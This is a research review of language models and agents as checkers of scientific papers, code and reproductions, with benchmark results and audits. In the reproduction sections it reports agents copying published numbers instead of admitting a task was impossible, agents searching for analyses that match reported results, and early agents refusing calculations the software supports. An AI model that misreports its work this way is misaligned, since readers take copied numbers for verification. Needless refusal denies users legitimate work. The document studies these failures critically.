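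To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The human reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found about 30% of the major errors planted in medical manuscripts, but the papers and errors differed too much to conclude that the checker is twice as good.

### Models, tasks and scoring rules

Recall in these tests ranges from almost zero to 81%. Some of that range comes from real differences between models. Given the same papers and the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 had recall about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields that Zubeldia and colleagues tested. When Teo and colleagues replaced the GPT model in one of the older review systems with a Claude model, the system caught considerably more contradictions.

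The share of errors a model finds also depends on how the errors were chosen. GPT-5 found 39% of the errors in FLAWS, 51% to 62% in *PaperAudit-Bench* and 60% in Bianchi and colleagues' recall test. Of the three, only FLAWS deliberately removed errors that the model that wrote them could find.

How many errors are detected can also depend on which model plants them. Tu and colleagues used eight models to write errors, and GPT-5's were the easiest to detect. In FLAWS, however, GPT-5's errors were harder to detect than Gemini's, possibly because GPT-5 was better at filtering out its own easy errors.

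What the model is asked to do probably accounts for another part of the range. When asked for a list of critical problems, o3 named the admitted error in 50% of the withdrawn papers, while none of the systems that wrote full reviews exceeded 16%. Both figures use o3 as the only judge. The underlying models also differed, so the request can't explain the whole gap. But Zubeldia and colleagues' test of detailed instructions, which kept the models the same, also suggests that the request matters.

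Scoring rules can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in FLAWS, which doesn't penalize wrong guesses and where a longer list is more likely to include the error. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, it narrowly beat GPT-5 for first place on a combined measure that also penalizes flags matching no planted error.

*SciReview*, a test with conceptual errors planted by experts, shows how penalizing false alarms changes the scores for the same set of answers. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, the highest recall of the three models tested. When any false alarm disqualified an answer, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. An author who wants to catch as many errors as possible before submission might choose GPT-5.4, while an editor who has to investigate every reported error might prefer Gemini.

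Changing the judge can make almost as much difference. Zhang and Abernethy had two models decide whether o3 had named the error that each paper's authors admitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted o3's answers for 80% of the papers, and o3 accepted them for 50%. Gemini sometimes guessed at a connection between the answer and the admitted error. In one case, it assumed that an unnumbered equation in o3's answer was equation 13, which the paper's authors had mentioned.

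The gap between SPOT's 6.1% precision and Bianchi and colleagues' 83% also comes largely from different definitions of a correct flag. In SPOT, a flag counts as correct only if it matches a listed error, and *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* acknowledges that the papers may contain other real errors. Bianchi and colleagues counted any real mistake, however small. Since nearly every paper seems to contain some small mistake, a checker that looks for all of them has a very high base rate.

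### Does broken reasoning change the review?

The tests so far give a model credit for mentioning an error. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) instead tests whether an error affects the review as a whole, by comparing reviews of the same paper before and after an edit. The method was published in a journal in 2026.

1. A model extracts the paper's results, the conclusions drawn from them and the findings that rest on those conclusions.
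2. It breaks one of these links. It may turn a correlation into a cause, add a result that no experiment supports, or weaken a number until the conclusion no longer follows.
3. It changes the text wherever needed to keep the paper fluent and consistent with the edit.
4. Separately, a model makes harmless edits, such as British spelling or a different layout.
5. An automatic reviewer reviews every version, and the researchers test whether the damaging edits change its reviews more than the harmless ones do.

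The study measured how many of a review's comments concern the soundness of the research, how positive the review is, and what score it gives. It used 133 papers and 931 edited versions, 391 of which had damaged reasoning.

None of the reviewers reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. The researchers also built a simulated reviewer that always commented on the flaw and lowered the score, and the method clearly detected its reaction. Averaged over the measures, its response was 1.7 times the normal variation between reviews of harmlessly edited papers, compared with 0.13 times for the most responsive real system.

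This result is weaker evidence than it seems that language-model reviewers miss bad reasoning. A reviewer might mention the flaw but drop another complaint about soundness, leaving the number of such comments unchanged. The test with the simulated reviewer shows that the method can detect a strong reaction, but not that it would detect a weak one. Some edits were also mild, such as one that changed a claim to beat certain earlier methods into a claim to beat all existing models. Human raters judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this was weak. Dycke and Gurevych did not give the edited papers to human reviewers, who might not have changed their scores either.

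The models are also old and include GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 was given a one-sentence request and found 67% to 69% of the general errors, which included contradictions between the abstract and the body, so newer models probably don't overlook such faults as a rule. They may still give the faults too little weight, since a review can mention a fatal flaw as one of 50 comments and still recommend acceptance.

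### Which errors models miss

Zubeldia and colleagues' results show which types of error two of the best systems find well and which they find poorly. GPT-5.5 worked from the detailed instructions.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
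| General content | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |

Numerical slips are among the easiest errors for these models to find, probably because the paper contains both of the conflicting statements. The same holds for many internal contradictions. Teo and colleagues mapped how each paper's statements support one another and found that models generally detected fewer contradictions the further they were from the main claim. A wrong detail deep in the experimental setup is therefore more likely to go unnoticed than a wrong headline result, even though the detail may have made that result possible.

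Misrepresented citations are hard for a model to detect when its training didn't cover the cited work. In astrophysics, Skepthical found many more of them than GPT-5.5 because Skepthical read the cited papers. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Skepthical without looking anything up, apparently because its training had covered more of the literature.

The evidence is mixed on how well models detect flawed inference. Tu and colleagues found that models detected faults in a method's logic fairly readily but had more trouble with subtle overclaiming and exaggerated language. An overclaim may not contradict anything in the paper, so the reviewer has to judge how much the evidence can support in order to object to it.

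Omissions give a reviewer even less to notice. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all deletions. In one paper, he removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. No system asked about this, though Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have. But models caught other planted omissions in his test, and Tu and colleagues found that missing ethical disclosures were comparatively easy to detect. Perhaps models more readily notice the absence of something that papers routinely include.

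These tests reveal less about interpretation, such as whether a result means what the authors think or applies beyond their sample. Zubeldia and colleagues left out interpretation, missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because such points rarely have one clear answer. Litvak included some points of this kind, and Refine.ink was among the weakest systems on causal inference and generalizability, although it led on statistical errors and internal consistency. None of these tests covers faults that appear only when someone compares the paper with its code.

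*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) comes closer to ordinary reviewing, because nobody planted the errors. Four Claude agents with different sets of instructions reviewed 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students in statistics, and the researchers compared their reports with reviews by fellow students. The agents and the students found largely different problems. There was no full list of the errors in each project, so the comparison cannot show which group found the larger share. The projects had to meet a high standard of reproducibility, which may have helped the agents more than the students. Each project took only about two weeks of work, so they may contain more mistakes than journal papers do.

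## Language-model critics of code and their false alarms

A fault like the misplaced blur filter shows up only when someone reads the code. Most evidence on how well language models find such faults comes from ordinary software and short programming exercises, where tests can usually show whether a program is correct. Research code, like the script with the blur filter, is often harder to judge.

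### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. The company trained ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters overlook a bug, training can make similar bugs more likely. OpenAI wanted CriticGPT to help raters notice bugs. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes suspicious parts of the answer and attaches a critique to each.

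McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it.

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Each contractor compared four reviews of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own descriptions. They rated whether a review caught the planted bug, whether it left out anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.
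3. A separate model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Further training adjusted the critic to write reviews that the reward model scored highly.

Training therefore rewarded CriticGPT for reviews that people would probably rate highly, and catching the planted bug was one way to get a high rating. The planted bugs mattered because they gave raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed with one another less when they had no known bug to refer to, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

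Longer reviews catch more bugs but also contain more false complaints. To control this trade-off, OpenAI added a search step. The program forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, keeps the most promising versions, and repeats the process until it has 28 candidate reviews. It then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a setting that the user chooses. Suppose one review quotes two passages and scores 2.0, while another quotes four and scores 1.4. With λ at 0.1, the shorter review wins by 2.2 to 1.8. With λ at 0.5, the longer one wins by 3.4 to 3.0. A higher λ makes the critic more thorough at the cost of more invented problems, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help raters most.

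### CriticGPT alone and with contractors

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught considerably more of the bugs. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' lower recall mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. CriticGPT also had the advantage of training on planted bugs like these. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, the preference for model reviews fell to 63%.

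In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's review as a draft to edit. They often deleted critiques and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more complete than those by people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the unaided human ones. The contractors seem to have mainly filtered the model's output. AIwire's *Using AI to Fix AI* (2024) reports OpenAI's headline figure that reviewers with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

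OpenAI also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, second contractors rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly 6% of the time. The comparison may overstate the critic's accuracy, because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted critiques that were wrong.

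OpenAI produced these results by testing its own model with its own contractors. The results also cover only short pieces of code in a single file, a limit that *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* acknowledges.

### Agents that review changes to whole projects

Newer code reviewers are agents that can search an entire project and run its programs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a test for these agents that uses pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before merging into a project.

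The researchers searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half, which came to light later. For each bug, the agent received the change, its description and the project as it stood before the change, but was not told that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three language models judged whether any finding matched the known bug. The researchers checked a sample of 40 tasks and found that 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have detected.

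| Model | Bugs caught before merging: found in top five | Bugs that escaped review: found in top five | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |

Recall across both groups rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Claude Opus 5, a model about five months newer. Part of the gain comes from longer lists of findings. When only the first finding counts, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about three percentage points on the first group and four on the second. The benchmark does not measure precision.

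Agents did best on severe bugs and on bugs visible in the changed lines. The odds of detection were about 2.6 times as high for a visible bug as for one that required knowledge of other files, the project's conventions or how the program behaves when run. Agents were less likely to detect bugs in large changes and in those that mixed code, tests and configuration. They were also less likely to detect bugs in changes meant to fix other bugs, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. Yang and colleagues ran the same test on 800 changes from two large private repositories at one company, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for just a fifth of the drop.

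When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the six leading models, agents inspected that file in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but they identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. Running code made up only 8% of the agents' steps, although it sometimes settled whether the code had a bug. In a project for downloading online videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the project's code on them and showed that the code worked for only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

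In other cases, agents trusted the author's description of what the code did. A change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, had a faulty condition, but a code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, and every model endorsed the condition. Using an agent to check whether a script matches a paper carries the same risk, because the paper is also a confident description of what the code should do.

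Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but they did not observe anyone working with an agent. They added the half that people had already caught to the 64.2% of the rest that the agent caught, which assumes that people would review just as well with the agent's findings in front of them. They also cite a controlled experiment in which model reviews did not help expert developers find more severe bugs.

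Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, and in their main tests they ran the models in Copilot CLI, a product of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Their finding that Copilot CLI outperformed Anthropic's Claude Code therefore needs independent confirmation. Bias is less of a concern in their comparison of models, because the leading models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Correct code that models reject

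Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often a critic rejects a correct program, which neither OpenAI nor Yang and colleagues did. They used more than 700 small Python tasks from three standard collections, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the requirement and one program, without running it, and decided whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked for a verdict alone, another for a verdict with an explanation, and a third for a verdict followed, if it was negative, by an explanation and a corrected program.

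Even with the simplest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in the HumanEval collection and 36% of those in the MBPP collection. (Jin and Chen call these errors false negatives because they treat "correct" as the positive answer.) With the longest prompt, it rejected 73% and 88%. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy ones it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. A team that used the longest prompt instead of the simplest would have caught fewer than 20 more buggy programs and had 267 more false alarms to investigate.

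In all three collections, all five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The size of the increase varied, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-positive rate on HumanEval rose only from 26% to 36%. Asking for an explanation without a correction had mixed effects, sometimes reducing false alarms. The models are no longer current, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's reviewers.

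Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half, the models claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on requirements that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. When the models were right to reject a program, they named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

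To reduce false alarms, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed correction through tests. If the original passed and the correction either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. The average false-positive rate on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16%, while the number of buggy programs accepted rose slightly. This result is better than a user could expect, because the filter used the collections' own tests, which also help define which programs are correct. A researcher with a new analysis script seldom has such tests.

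### When the reasons come before the verdict

Newer models make the same kind of mistake when they review hardware designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of short Verilog descriptions of circuits. Each pair had a correct and a buggy design for the same specification. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models, and simulation confirmed which design was correct. The reviewing models could not run simulations.

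Together, the models wrongly rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. False alarms varied widely among seven models that missed few bugs.

| Model | Buggy designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
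| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 missed the same share of bugs, but if one design in ten were faulty, about 86% of Haiku's rejections would be right, compared with 27% of GPT-5.4's. The models misapplied rules of the language, objected to legal constructs, and invented requirements, as the models in Jin and Chen's study had done.

Most of the models' answers gave the verdict before the reason. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason given after the verdict cannot influence it. In 15 cases, a model contradicted its own verdict when it worked through the design in its explanation. When Mahmud put the reason first and told the models to trace the circuit step by step, all 15 verdicts were correct. Three models that normally gave short answers improved by 11 to 16 percentage points, mainly because they rejected fewer correct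 designs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on the three models that had improved. Asking for the reason before the verdict, without the instruction to trace the circuit, raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Adding the tracing instruction but keeping the verdict first made the answers three times as long and lowered accuracy by about a point. This may help explain Jin and Chen's results, since their prompts also asked for the explanation after the verdict. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority answer did not help either, because the five answers were nearly always the same.

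The study also bears on how far to trust tests with planted bugs. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one made by changing a single operation or value, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. By contrast, people wrote CriticGPT's planted bugs to be hard to find, and humans had more trouble catching them than ChatGPT's natural mistakes. Simulations supplied the labels in Mahmud's study, and they wrongly marked six designs as buggy because of quirks in the simulator. Mahmud removed these designs, which had accounted for half of all the apparent missed bugs.

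### What a wrong critique does to a correct answer

A false alarm wastes reading time and does further harm if someone acts on it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured this harm using 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers that a program could grade. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer model, which did not know the correct answer, then accepted or rejected each solution. After a rejection, Gemini received the criticism and could revise its answer once.

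| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers put right | Correct answers made wrong | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (itself) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini found the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected 18 of its own correct answers. It kept the correct answer in 15 of those cases and changed to a wrong one in the other three. The number of correct answers lost was low more because Gemini usually didn't act on these false alarms than because its reviews were good. An author, human or machine, who followed the reviews more often could have lost many more correct answers.

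OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the reviewer from another company, found fewer errors, but its objections were almost always right, and its reviews led to a statistically significant improvement in the final score. Gemini's gain from reviewing itself was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between the two final scores. These results come from one set of mathematics problems and one author model, so they don't show how large the effects would be for code.

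Tanveer chose three examples from the transcripts to show how the reviews went wrong. In one, Gemini as author had correctly answered 17. Gemini as reviewer claimed that the 17 sets of three points might not give 17 different circles, citing a real theorem about circles and triangles. The argument was wrong, but Gemini as author accepted it and changed the answer to 7. In another, the reviewer stated a formula for placing bishops on a chessboard without justifying it. The formula gives 42, but the correct answer is 38.

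The third example is a false endorsement. Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems, approved an answer of 6 where the correct answer was 133. It fluently repeated the author's steps and described the area calculation as correct, with no sign that it had checked anything. Such an approval can mislead a reader as much as a false criticism, and it leaves the reader no specific complaint to check.

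### What developers did with automated comments

The telecommunications company Ericsson built a code review tool from small, freely available models of the Llama 2 generation. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, asked nine experienced developers to use it in their daily work for 15 days. Two used it regularly, five sometimes and two only once. Four said it had saved them time. When asked about unsatisfactory reviews, four said the tool sometimes only explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant points and two said it got facts wrong.

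In a separate survey, Ericsson developers commented on the tool's reviews of ten pieces of company code. Ten of their comments were negative, eight neutral and six positive. Ramesh and colleagues, who work at Ericsson and were evaluating their own tool, call the results encouraging. The surveys did not measure whether developers who used the tool released fewer bugs, and the models are now several generations old.

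Yang and colleagues cite a larger industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Ramesh and colleagues describe similar findings from an evaluation of a commercial tool and attribute the delay to redundant or inaccurate suggestions. Some of the extra time may also have gone into fixing real bugs. The share of comments that developers act on does not show whether it did, because a developer may change correct code to satisfy a wrong comment, as Gemini did with its answer of 17.

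## Tools that rerun a study to check its results

Reading a script can reveal that it filters the wrong pictures, but a checker has to run it to see what numbers it produces. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to reproduce a result from the original data. A checker can run the original code, write new code from the paper's description, or try other reasonable analyses to see whether the finding holds. Most automated tools do one of the first two, called rerunning and rebuilding below. Collecting new data is a separate task, usually called replication.

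### One reproduction, step by step

An automated reproduction has six steps. What can go wrong differs from step to step, and so does who is likely to notice.

1. Read the claims. The agent lists the tables and figures to reproduce and the values in them. It may misread a value or skip a difficult result. When Kohler and colleagues checked their table reader on 24 tables, it made occasional small errors in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages. Someone has to compare the list with the paper to notice.
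2. Obtain the code and data. Files may be missing or private, which the agent will usually discover. It may not realize that a script only prints results the authors saved earlier, so that running it reproduces the table without repeating the experiment. The authors would know. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Artisan*, built an agent that writes a script to regenerate a paper's results, with a check for copied values.
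3. Rebuild the environment. Old code often needs software that has since changed, or looks for files in a folder that exists only on the author's computer. The program crashes, so the agent notices at once. But an edit that gets the program running can also change the analysis, and a reader can see that only in a record of the edits.
4. Run the code. A full run may take too long, so the agent runs a smaller version or gives up. Its report has to state what it ran, or readers may take a partial check for a complete one.
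5. Compare the output with the reported numbers. Rounding, random starting values or a different unit can make a correct result look wrong. The authors are likely to notice, if anyone asks them.
6. Explain the differences. The cause may lie in the paper, the code, the environment or the agent's own work. An author can sometimes settle the question in a sentence, while an outsider may need hours.

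Some tools repeat the later steps until the numbers match. The system in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) writes code from the methods section and runs it. A language model then scores how closely the output matches the published table, from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, the system revises its code and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Retrying corrects misreadings of the paper, but it also amounts to a search for any analysis that gives the published number, so a match after many attempts is weaker evidence than a match on the first.

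### Rerunning the authors' code

CORE-Bench, introduced in 2024, tests whether agents can reproduce results in computer science, social science and medicine from the original code and data. The best agent at the time used GPT-4o and succeeded on 19% of the hardest tasks. In a later evaluation, the same agent software with Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51.1%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports much higher rates for newer agents on its own test.

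Their test has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers kept only results that were identical when they ran the code three times by hand, so that a wrong answer could be attributed to the agent. They added ten tasks that were impossible to complete because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers tested each agent with only the code and data, then with the paper's PDF as well. The figures below are averages over three runs.

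| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the paper | Codex | Codex with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks correct | 93.4% | 94.5% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| Impossible tasks recognized | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 90.0% |

Much of the difference between the agents came from how well they rebuilt the environment. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because it could not install a missing package or correct a file path, while Claude Code always got the code to run. About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong. The prompts for the two agents also differed slightly, because Codex needed extra guidance on repairing code.

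Memory of the published results probably doesn't explain the high scores. Claude Code did no worse on papers published after its training data ended, and it could fully identify only 11% of the papers from their anonymized files.

The bottom row of the table shows that Claude Code, when given the paper, gave wrong answers on more than a third of the impossible tasks, though ten tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. This is the worst mistake a checker can make, because a reader would take the copied number for a confirmation. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the prompt could push agents to search for an analysis that matched the reported result.

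None of these figures estimates how much of social science is reproducible, since the researchers had chosen results that they could reproduce themselves.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

Kohler and colleagues gave their agents the data but not the code. One model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out every number in the results tables. Agents that had never seen the paper then wrote programs to fill in the blanks. In early versions of the system, the agents could see the results and often copied them, so the researchers also checked the programs for numbers that an agent had typed in instead of calculating.

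The test covered 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced. The three best agents agreed with the paper on whether a coefficient was positive or negative in roughly 85% to 91% of cases. GPT-5.4, running in the open-source program OpenCode, did best overall. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones.

That is a loose standard for a reproduction from the same data. If a paper reports an effect of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.8, any value from about 0.4 to 3.6 passes. The result shows that a rebuilt analysis usually supports a broadly similar conclusion, not that it reproduces the published numbers.

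Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the failures to papers that described their methods incompletely, and fewer to mistakes by the agents. A GPT-5.4 agent diagnosed the failures by comparing the original code with the new code. GPT-5.4 had also written some of the failed programs, so the diagnosis would be more convincing if people checked it.

Rebuilding is harder when the agent has only the paper and the calculation is long. *PRBench* (2026) has 30 tasks that experts at Peking University chose from published physics papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum optics. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% on a combined measure of understanding the method, writing correct code, matching the data and completing the task.

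### An audit of 111 physics papers

The largest audit by a single agent setup is in computational physics, where a checker can often recalculate a result without the authors' files. For *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) collected 111 open-access papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates material properties from quantum mechanics. For each paper, a new Claude Opus 4.6 agent read the text, planned and ran the calculations, and compared its results with the paper's, usually within two to four hours.

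The agents checked 571 numerical claims and got within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of them and within 10% for 83.2%. Each agent decided which claims fitted its time limit, so these figures leave out many of the most demanding calculations. Early agents also refused calculations that the software can do. Adding two short files of usage notes, and a rule to consult them before giving up, ended these refusals in a test on 15 papers.

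Without being asked to criticize the papers, the agents raised 88 substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers, or 42% of the collection. In one case, an agent calculated a splitting between energy levels in a single layer of tungsten disulfide as 429 millielectronvolts, while the paper gave 571. The agent's procedure reproduced the paper's value for a related material to within 2%, so it was less likely that the agent had made a mistake. Huang later looked up the experimental values, which are 400 to 410 millielectronvolts.

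The agents raised three of the 88 concerns while reading, 22 after a calculation failed, 49 after comparing a successful calculation with the paper, and 14 after a further cross-check. Huang's audit thus shows that calculation turns up problems that an agent misses when it reads the same paper for another purpose. It does not support Huang's broader conclusion that criticism comes from reproduction and not from reading, because the agents were told to read for a plan, not for faults. Models that are told to look for faults find many by reading alone, as Bianchi and colleagues' checker did.

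The 42% is the share of papers with concerns, whether or not anyone confirmed an error. The concerns also varied between runs. When Huang had agents on two machines work through the same 12 papers independently, the two sets of agents raised overlapping kinds of substantive concern for only five papers.

Huang then had agents study one paper in depth, a 2016 article in *Nature Communications* about transistors made from very thin layers of arsenic and antimony. People first had to help repair an old simulation program. After that, an agent listed 14 concerns and tested several.

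The most important problem was that the paper had set the electrical resistance of the transistor's contacts to zero. In the agents' final calculation, a device with a 5-nanometre gate would meet its performance target only if this resistance stayed below 31 ohm-micrometres. The lowest value achieved in experiments with such materials is 123. The paper's conclusion for 7 nanometres still held, but its headline claim for 5 nanometres did not. The journal's published reviews raised 21 concerns but did not include this one.

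The calculation showed that another of the agent's criticisms was wrong. The paper had used a method known to underestimate a material's band gap, a property that affects how a transistor switches. The agent expected a better method to show the device switching more sharply. The recalculated gap was 69% larger, but the switching was slightly less sharp, and the agent recorded that its expectation had failed. A reviewer that only read the paper could have published the criticism with a plausible explanation.

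### Audits with the authors involved

Software conferences have long asked volunteers to run the code behind accepted papers, but the work is slow and the verdicts are inconsistent. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes the differences between reviewers, conferences and years to a lack of explicit standards. Several conferences tried agents for this work in 2026.

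*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a pre-publication audit of the 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. Each paper's authors first completed a checklist for every table and figure, giving the command to run, the expected output and any part that outsiders could not reproduce. A GPT-5.5 agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 results. A second agent reviewed the first agent's findings and decided whether the authors needed to act, and people approved each request before it was sent.

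| | Authors asked to act | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run produced new output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Run produced no new output | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 113 | 133 |

Treating every failed run as a fault in the paper would have been correct for 17 of 85 results, a precision of 20%. Many checks failed because the full experiment needed more time or computing power than the audit allowed. Three successful runs also gave output that was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

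The 20 requests concerned ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, nine of them in a single submission. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every request. In six cases, the agent recommended closing the request because the team had supplied the missing code, even though the agent had not fully reproduced the result. The agent also made mistakes, such as reporting a calculation as missing when its code was elsewhere in the submission. A human reviewer withdrew that finding.

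To see what the checklists contributed, Dong and colleagues audited the ten papers again, three times with the authors' answers and three times with blank forms. The agent asked for action in 58% of its assessments with the answers and 72% without them. Some of the extra requests were probably false alarms about things the authors had explained in their answers. But the answers also guided where the agent looked, and an author can leave a fault outside that area. Even with the same checklist, the number of results needing action ranged from 21 to 25 out of 39 across audits.

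The MLSys conference on machine-learning systems ran a similar audit in 2026. According to Dong and colleagues, authors fixed or clarified the problems the agent found, and the agent checked their replies. For some papers, the agent inspected training logs that the authors supplied instead of repeating the training. Such a check can show that a table matches the logs, but it relies on the logs being genuine and complete.

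### The ICML reproductions

In July and August 2026, Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a much larger and looser effort, inviting the public to reproduce ICML papers with their own coding agents. Participants published a logbook for each attempt, and an automated judge gave a verdict on every claim. A full reproduction or a full refutation earned two points, a small-scale reproduction earned one, and an inconclusive attempt earned none. This scoring did not reward siding with a paper's authors, but it still gave participants a reason to prefer a definite verdict to an honest inconclusive one.

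In 19 days, 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The organizer's account, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid), reports that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim, 266 were fully reproduced, and 23% had at least one claim that a participant refuted or contested. Some of these problems were real, including a flawed theorem and a program that optimized a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. Authors confirmed several findings and began corrections.

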